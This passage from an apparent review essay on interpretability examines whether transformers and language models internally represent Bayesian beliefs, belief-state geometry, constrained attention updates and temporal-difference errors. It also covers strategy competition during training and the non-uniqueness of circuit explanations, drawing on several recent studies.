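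Passing the test also doesn't show that the network represents uncertainty. The Bayesian assistant's recommendation depends only on its average weights, so a network that stored a single best guess for each weight could respond correctly to every edit. Uncertainty matters when new evidence arrives, because a confident belief should change less than an uncertain one. A stricter experiment would give the network two beliefs with the same average but different certainty, show it another choice by the user, and check whether the beliefs change by different amounts.

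The comparison on the last requirement also somewhat favors the Bayes-trained model. Suppose the user is equally likely to be any of three types. Two types prefer flight 1 by 0.1, and the third prefers flight 2 by 0.5. The Bayesian assistant recommends flight 2 because it has the higher expected utility, but the user is more likely to choose flight 1. A model trained to predict the user's choice should therefore predict flight 1, and the researchers would count this as a failure to turn beliefs into choices properly. This bias cannot explain the whole difference between the models, because the Bayes-trained one also predicted users' actual choices better.

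Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the Bayes-trained network updates its belief round by round or combines all the evidence at the end, the two options in the coin example. They restricted which earlier tokens the network could use. Its agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when it had only the connections needed for updating round by round, and to 0.68 when it had only those needed for combining the evidence at the end. Blocking the same number of connections at random reduced agreement to about chance. The network therefore seems closer to combining the evidence at the end, but neither description fits well, and a network may also perform badly under restrictions that were not applied in training.

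The edits also worked in Llama 3.1 8B, though less well than in Gemma. In Qwen 2.5 7B, their results were near chance, and the explicit calculation helped both versions about equally, by 0.07 for the Bayes-trained one and 0.06 for the answer-trained one. Qiu and colleagues had already found that copying the assistant raised the accuracy of Qwen's recommendations from 37% to 68%. But when they asked Qwen to state the user's preferences, recommendations calculated from its answers were right only 36% of the time, barely above chance. The same training may have given Qwen a different mechanism from Gemma's, or the edits may not suit Qwen's activations.

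The researchers deliberately trained in all of this behavior. The experiments show that a language model can learn to act on something like a Bayesian belief by copying a Bayesian, but they don't show that pretraining produces such a mechanism. The original Gemma barely beat guessing, which is some evidence that pretraining doesn't produce one for this task. Tsvilodub and colleagues find that the Bayes-trained model only partly meets the last two requirements, and conclude that it is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

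### Beliefs, statements and actions in games

Models without this special training show larger gaps. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b play three games in which each player lacks some important information. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose action A or B, and the model has to work out the opponent's habits. The other two were The Chameleon, a party game in which players give one-word clues to find the player who doesn't know the secret word, and a small version of poker.

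The researchers trained linear probes to predict the hidden information from the models' activations just before they acted, and also asked the models to state it. The probes were more accurate than the statements in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers used a cruder method instead of a trained probe. As a check, they trained similar predictors directly on the facts in the prompt. These came close to the probes when the task only required counting the opponent's actions, but were near chance on harder quantities. The models had therefore done some of the inference themselves.

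The models' internal updates became less Bayesian as the games went on. If one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another plays it 63% of the time, each A should add ln(0.63/0.28), or 0.81, to the log odds of the second type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount early on but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' internal updates and the Bayesian ones had fallen to less than half its initial value.

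The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. Suppose A pays 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B always pays 3. If the decoded belief is that the opponent has a 70% chance of playing A, then A is worth 4.8 points on average and the model should always choose it. If the model chose A only 60% of the time, it would average 4.08 points. Sobotka and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that the best response to the decoded belief scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, the best response achieved 96% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

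Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but they were much less reliable when the best response was B. The models still preferred A when the prompt listed B first. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between beliefs and actions mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

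Steering the model towards a different belief about the opponent, which Bigelow and colleagues treat as a change of prior, had only a modest effect. It moved the model's play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials of the two-action games, where chance is 50%. One objection is that a probe may find only part of a belief that is spread across the network, so the real belief could affect actions more strongly than the steering suggests. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the payoff comparison doesn't depend on steering, and that accurate information was available when the model acted, whatever form its own belief took. The reply is sound, but the probe was trained on thousands of games labeled with the hidden answers, which the model was never given. The experiment therefore shows that the models left useful information unused, but not that they held a belief and ignored it.

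Anyone who hopes to infer a model's goals by reading its beliefs, as in the earlier example of Alice's poker hand, first has to show that those beliefs affect its actions. An observer who merely assumed that Llama acted on its decoded belief might conclude that it valued the letter A above points.

The models could also play well when probes could not reliably find a belief that a theorist would expect them to need. In one version of the two-action game, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs, and the model had to work out how each type would play. The probes were least accurate in this version, sometimes close to chance. Yet Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, better than in versions where the type was easier to read. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models responded directly to the opponent's past actions and the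 payoffs, without working out the type.

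## Predicting internal structure from a theory of behavior

When a theory of behavior specifies exactly what a network should contain, it is harder for the theorist to dismiss a failed probe by saying that researchers looked for the wrong thing. For some kinds of training data, researchers can calculate what a perfect predictor has to keep track of, then check whether a trained network contains that information.

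### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with hidden Markov processes. Such a process has a state that the observer cannot see. At each step the state may change, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the process emits a token that gives some evidence about the state.

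Suppose the hidden state is a switch that points left or right. Before each token, the switch flips with a probability of 10%. The process then emits X 70% of the time if the switch points left and 30% of the time if it points right, and otherwise emits Y. Before any evidence, each position has a probability of 0.5. One X raises the probability of left to 0.7. The switch may then flip, so before the next token this probability falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A second X raises it to

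(0.66 × 0.7) / (0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.3) = 0.82

and a Y would instead lower it to 0.45. Unlike with flips of a single coin, the order matters. X followed by Y gives 0.45 and Y followed by X gives 0.55, because the later token is better evidence of where the switch points now.

For any hidden Markov process, the update is

new belief = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

where η lists the probabilities of the hidden states and T(x) is a table. Each entry in the table is the probability that the process moves from one particular state to another and emits token x.

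With two hidden states, a belief is a single number, so all beliefs lie on a line. With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Plotting the belief after every possible sequence gives a pattern that researchers can calculate before they train any network. For a three-state process called Mess3, the pattern is a fractal, with detail that repeats at smaller scales.

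Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict Mess3's tokens without showing it the hidden states. They used linear regression to look for the pattern in the residual stream, the activations that each layer reads and adds to. They found the same fractal, which became clearer as training went on. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the regression put every point near the center of the triangle, so the regression alone doesn't produce the fractal.

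The Mess3 experiment could not show whether the network tracked beliefs or only forecasts. As in the switch example, the forecast for the next step is a linear function of the belief, so a network that stored only its forecast would pass the same test. The researchers therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. After the first bit, the forecast for the second is the same whether the first was 0 or 1, but a good predictor still has to remember the first bit to predict the third.

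An observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs. The distances between them explained 95% of the variance in the distances between their representations in the network, while differences in next-token forecasts explained only 31%. The comparison favors beliefs somewhat because the researchers had fitted the regression to them. But the regression could not have worked if the activations had distinguished only between forecasts.

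The theory did not specify where in the network the beliefs would be. For the second process, the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without storing beliefs in a form that linear regression can read. Accurate prediction therefore does not guarantee the linear pattern, which is an empirical finding about trained networks. The study did not test how the network updates its beliefs or whether it uses them.

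The same theory makes exact predictions about behavior. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) calculates how a network's loss should fall as it reads more of a sequence. Small transformers approached these curves during training.

### Adding the limits of attention

Bayes' rule updates beliefs step by step, with each belief depending on the one before. Attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to the current position, combines all the earlier tokens at once in a weighted sum within each layer. A single layer therefore cannot first calculate the belief after the third token and then use it to interpret the fourth. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what belief updating might look like under this restriction.

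Their formula starts from the belief before any evidence, π, and adds a correction for each token, calculated as if that token were the only one observed:

constrained belief = π + Σ [P(current state | that token alone) − π]

In the switch example, the latest token moves the belief up or down by 0.2. The correction for an earlier token is multiplied by 0.8 for each step since then, because the switch may have flipped. The table compares the results with Bayes' rule.

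| Tokens so far | Bayesian belief in "left" | Constrained belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| X, Y | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| X, X | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| X, X, X | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| X, X, X, X | 0.90 | 1.09 |

The constrained belief is too extreme when the tokens agree, and the last value is not a valid probability. But after attention, a feed-forward network in the same transformer layer processes each position separately and can correct the result.

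Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and examined the activations between attention and the feed-forward network. They found a fractal that differed from the Bayesian one and closely matched the constrained formula. After the feed-forward network, the activations matched the Bayesian pattern. A theory that ignored the limits of attention would have correctly predicted the final activations but not the intermediate ones.

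The formula also specifies how much attention each earlier token should receive. If Mess3's state moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the influence of a token n steps back should be proportional to (1 − 3x)^n. With x = 0.15, tokens one, two and three steps back should count 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 times as much as the current one. When x is above 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, so the influence of earlier tokens should alternate between positive and negative. The same would happen with a switch that flips 90% of the time, where an X one step ago suggests the switch now points right.

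Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single attention head (one unit that performs this operation) cannot produce the alternating pattern. Two heads can, if one adds and the other subtracts. As expected, networks with one head predicted these processes worse and formed only part of the Bayesian pattern. Networks with two heads formed the full pattern, and the calculation was split between the heads as the formula implies.

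This is the strongest case so far for including a resource limit in a rational model of a network. The limit comes from the transformer's known design and has no fitted parameter. In the general resource-rational formula, it restricts the set of procedures the system can run. It also explains a failure that the Bayesian theory alone would not predict, since models with one attention head and models with two face the same prediction problem.

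The researchers did not make all of these predictions in advance. They noticed that attention faded at about the rate (1 − 3x)^n before they derived the rest of the theory. The intermediate pattern matched best when each state emitted its own token 20% to 60% of the time, and the match gradually worsened outside that range. Tokens would carry no information at a rate of one third, so the evidence within the range is fairly weak, and adding separate corrections is a better approximation when evidence is weak. The formula also gave the wrong sign for part of the activations at the first two positions, and the researchers could not explain why. They had no formula for what the feed-forward network does.

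The study shows that a limit on computation shapes the mechanism, but not that the constrained update is the best one available under that limit. A network that had to produce its output immediately after attention could do better by shrinking the corrections, since successive tokens partly repeat the same information.

Feder and Urbanke suggest a similar division of labor, in which attention gathers statistics and the feed-forward network turns them into a prediction. Their results also suggest that a lack of depth may make predictions worse. In a harder version of their task with paired symbols, the code linking pairs to tokens changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer networks had a loss 0.13 to 0.14 bits per token higher than a predictor that knew the source. This gap was slightly larger than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignored the hidden pairs. Eight-layer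 networks reduced the gap to 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 bits of a Bayesian predictor that took the pairs into account. But the deeper networks also trained on four times as many sequences, so depth may not explain the whole improvement.

### Looking for beliefs in language models

Nobody can write down the hidden process behind ordinary text, so researchers cannot calculate the correct beliefs about it. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 artificial hidden Markov processes. Each model had to infer from the prompt both how the process behaved and what state it was in.

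At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. Where beliefs in theory contain more information than forecasts, the probes recovered more information than forecasts contain, and they found no difference for Mess3, where the two are equivalent. The researchers also edited the part of the activations the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as accurate when the new values represented a suitable belief, but became much worse when they represented an unrelated one. This is evidence that the models use the information, which Shai and colleagues had not tested.

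The models' predictions were worse than their activations would suggest. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, yet Qwen3.5-9B typically did about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The activations seem to contain information that the model doesn't fully use, as in the strategic games described earlier. A summary of the last few letters may also approximate the correct belief, so a successful probe does not show that the model updates its belief one letter at a time.

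*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Gemma 2 2B generated the text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions in its activations. The active direction was the hidden state. At each token, it had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved around a ring of the eight directions. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter network on this text alone.

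A probe of the new network recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The direction it ranked most likely was the active one 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma's probabilities. However, a probe of a second network, trained on text that jumped between the eight directions at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same text. Most of the result comes from recognizing which direction is active, and only the remaining 0.08 seems to come from learning the order of the ring. The two networks did equally well in the part of each document before the first change of state, where the order doesn't help.

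The evidence is even thinner when researchers have not built in a hidden state. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar patterns in a large pretrained model, in which only one candidate passed both a predictive test and a causal intervention test.

A further difficulty is the number of possible states. Five independent processes with three states each have 243 combinations, so a single belief about all of them needs 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs need only ten. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that networks separate such beliefs, which makes the theory more plausible for language, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that models represent their beliefs in numerical tasks along curved surfaces, so adding a straight steering vector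 to change a belief may produce activations that correspond to no belief.

### A learning signal from psychology

Theories of how animals learn from rewards also make predictions about internal structure. In temporal-difference learning, an agent keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth and corrects it whenever events turn out better or worse than expected. The correction depends on the error

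δ = r + γ × (value of the best next action) − (current estimate)

where r is the immediate reward and γ is how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. Neuroscientists have linked this error to the chemical dopamine in several species.

Suppose an agent's estimate for going left is 2. It goes left, receives nothing, and reaches a place where its estimate for the best action is 5. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so the agent raises its estimate for going left. With γ = 0, only immediate rewards would count, so the error would be −2 and the agent would lower its estimate.

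In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for this error inside Llama 3 70B. Llama played a game in which it made two choices in a row and only the second earned a reward. It often learned the best route, and a temporal-difference model fitted its choices better than a model that used only immediate rewards.

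The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from each of Llama's 80 layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that best matched the error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Setting it to zero made Llama play worse and less like a temporal-difference learner. Removing the feature in that layer least correlated with the error did not make Llama's play less like a temporal-difference learner's.

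In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk around 15 connected places and predicted each next step. Temporal-difference learning can also be used here, to learn which places tend to follow later. The temporal-difference error correlated with a feature in Llama at 0.60, whereas simple surprise at the next place reached only 0.18. Removing the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible score was about 25%, because most places had four possible successors.

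The comparison with surprise is useful because it tests a rival signal. But a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variance, and it was the best match from a search through 80 layers. The least correlated feature is a weak control, since it may do little in the task. The study covers one model and does not identify the circuit that calculates the error.

This prediction also differed in kind from those of Shai and Piotrowski. Temporal-difference learning is a procedure, so the prediction belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, and next-token training doesn't require a model to use that procedure. Demircan and colleagues suggest that it might help a model represent longer stretches of the future. If so, a rational analysis could explain why the procedure is useful, but the idea of looking for it came from psychology and neuroscience.

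### When the mechanism surprised the theory

Examining a network's internals sometimes reveals something that a theory of its behavior left out. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) returned to the question of why some networks learn to copy labels from the prompt and later stop. They trained two-layer transformers on a smaller version of the 2023 task, in which the network sees two labeled images of handwritten characters and must label a third.

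The networks again learned to copy and then stopped. Their later strategy used what they had learned about each character, but unlike plain recall, it worked only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong image. Without that label, accuracy was barely above chance.

The two strategies also shared the second layer, which finds a label and copies it to the output. In the earlier strategy, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows it, and the second layer finds the label whose image matches the new one. In the later strategy, the first layer no longer passes on information about the image. It probably converts each label into a typical example of its character, which the second layer can match with the new image.

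To test this account, the researchers combined layers from different stages of training. After the second layer had formed, replacing it with its end-of-training version hardly changed the network's behavior at any stage. Holding the first layer fixed stopped the change of strategy.

More surprisingly, each strategy can help the other to form. When the researchers changed the labels in every prompt so that only copying would work, the networks had difficulty learning it. They learned it quickly when given a second layer from a network that had switched to the later strategy. A second layer from a network whose training never required copying also helped, but only if it was taken after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Before that it did not help, and afterwards it had become too specialized.

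The account of two competing predictors weighs the lower loss of memorizing against its greater complexity, but it cannot represent how building one strategy makes the other easier to build. It compares the sizes of two complete programs, so a component that both need adds to both sizes and largely cancels out. A memorizing predictor would also give the right answer when the correct label was missing from the prompt, which these networks could barely do.

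For the most part, though, the two explanations address different questions. The formula describes which strategy a network favors once it can carry out both, while Singh and colleagues explain how the network acquires them. In a simple mathematical model of the shared circuits, copying fades only if the later strategy eventually achieves a lower loss. In the experiments, copying was at a disadvantage because the matching image in the prompt was a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers used the identical drawing, copying persisted, even in a 12-layer network. The formula also predicts this important result, because evidence for switching cannot build up without a difference in loss.

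If someone installed a ready-made second layer before training, the data and both ideal predictors would stay the same. A complexity cost estimated from Python code therefore implies no change in when copying appears, but the experiments with transplanted layers suggest it would appear sooner. A resource-rational model could account for this only if its complexity cost depended on what the network had already learned.

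### More than one mechanistic explanation

A network may also have more than one valid circuit description. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations of one tiny network, then repeated the search with larger hidden layers. As the size of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they instead started from algorithms and looked for parts of each network that could implement them, fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one solution.

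One reply is that these results may not apply to large models that have learned from rich data. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three small pretrained language models on questions that require two steps, such as identifying Scar from a description that requires first identifying Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons while the model answered the first step, then copied them into the model as it processed the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the correct one.

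Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. The explanation was usually less ambiguous in the more confident cases, at least among the 12 selected neurons.

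Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an intervention can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons contributed to this preference, but their signal was nearly the same whatever the question. Unlike those neurons, Demircan's feature did vary with the error, but replacing its value with one from another point in the game would still be a stricter test than setting it to zero.

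Méloux and colleagues discuss what researchers could require of an explanation if prediction and control are not enough. One option is to prefer the smallest circuit, but one extra connection is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Another is to require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. This idea comes from causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple algorithm describes a complicated system. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that causal abstraction either holds or fails, so it cannot grade partial explanations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) adds that the mapping between network and algorithm may be too complicated to provide any insight.

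Combining several kinds of evidence is more promising, provided that researchers don't choose the analysis after seeing the results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven reasonable choices in the analysis of circuits and finds that the evidence does not hold up when they change. A theory fixed in advance leaves researchers fewer such choices. An alternative to Piotrowski's account would have to produce the same intermediate fractal, fading of attention and need for a second head. Many more mechanisms would fit the bare claim that a network represents beliefs.
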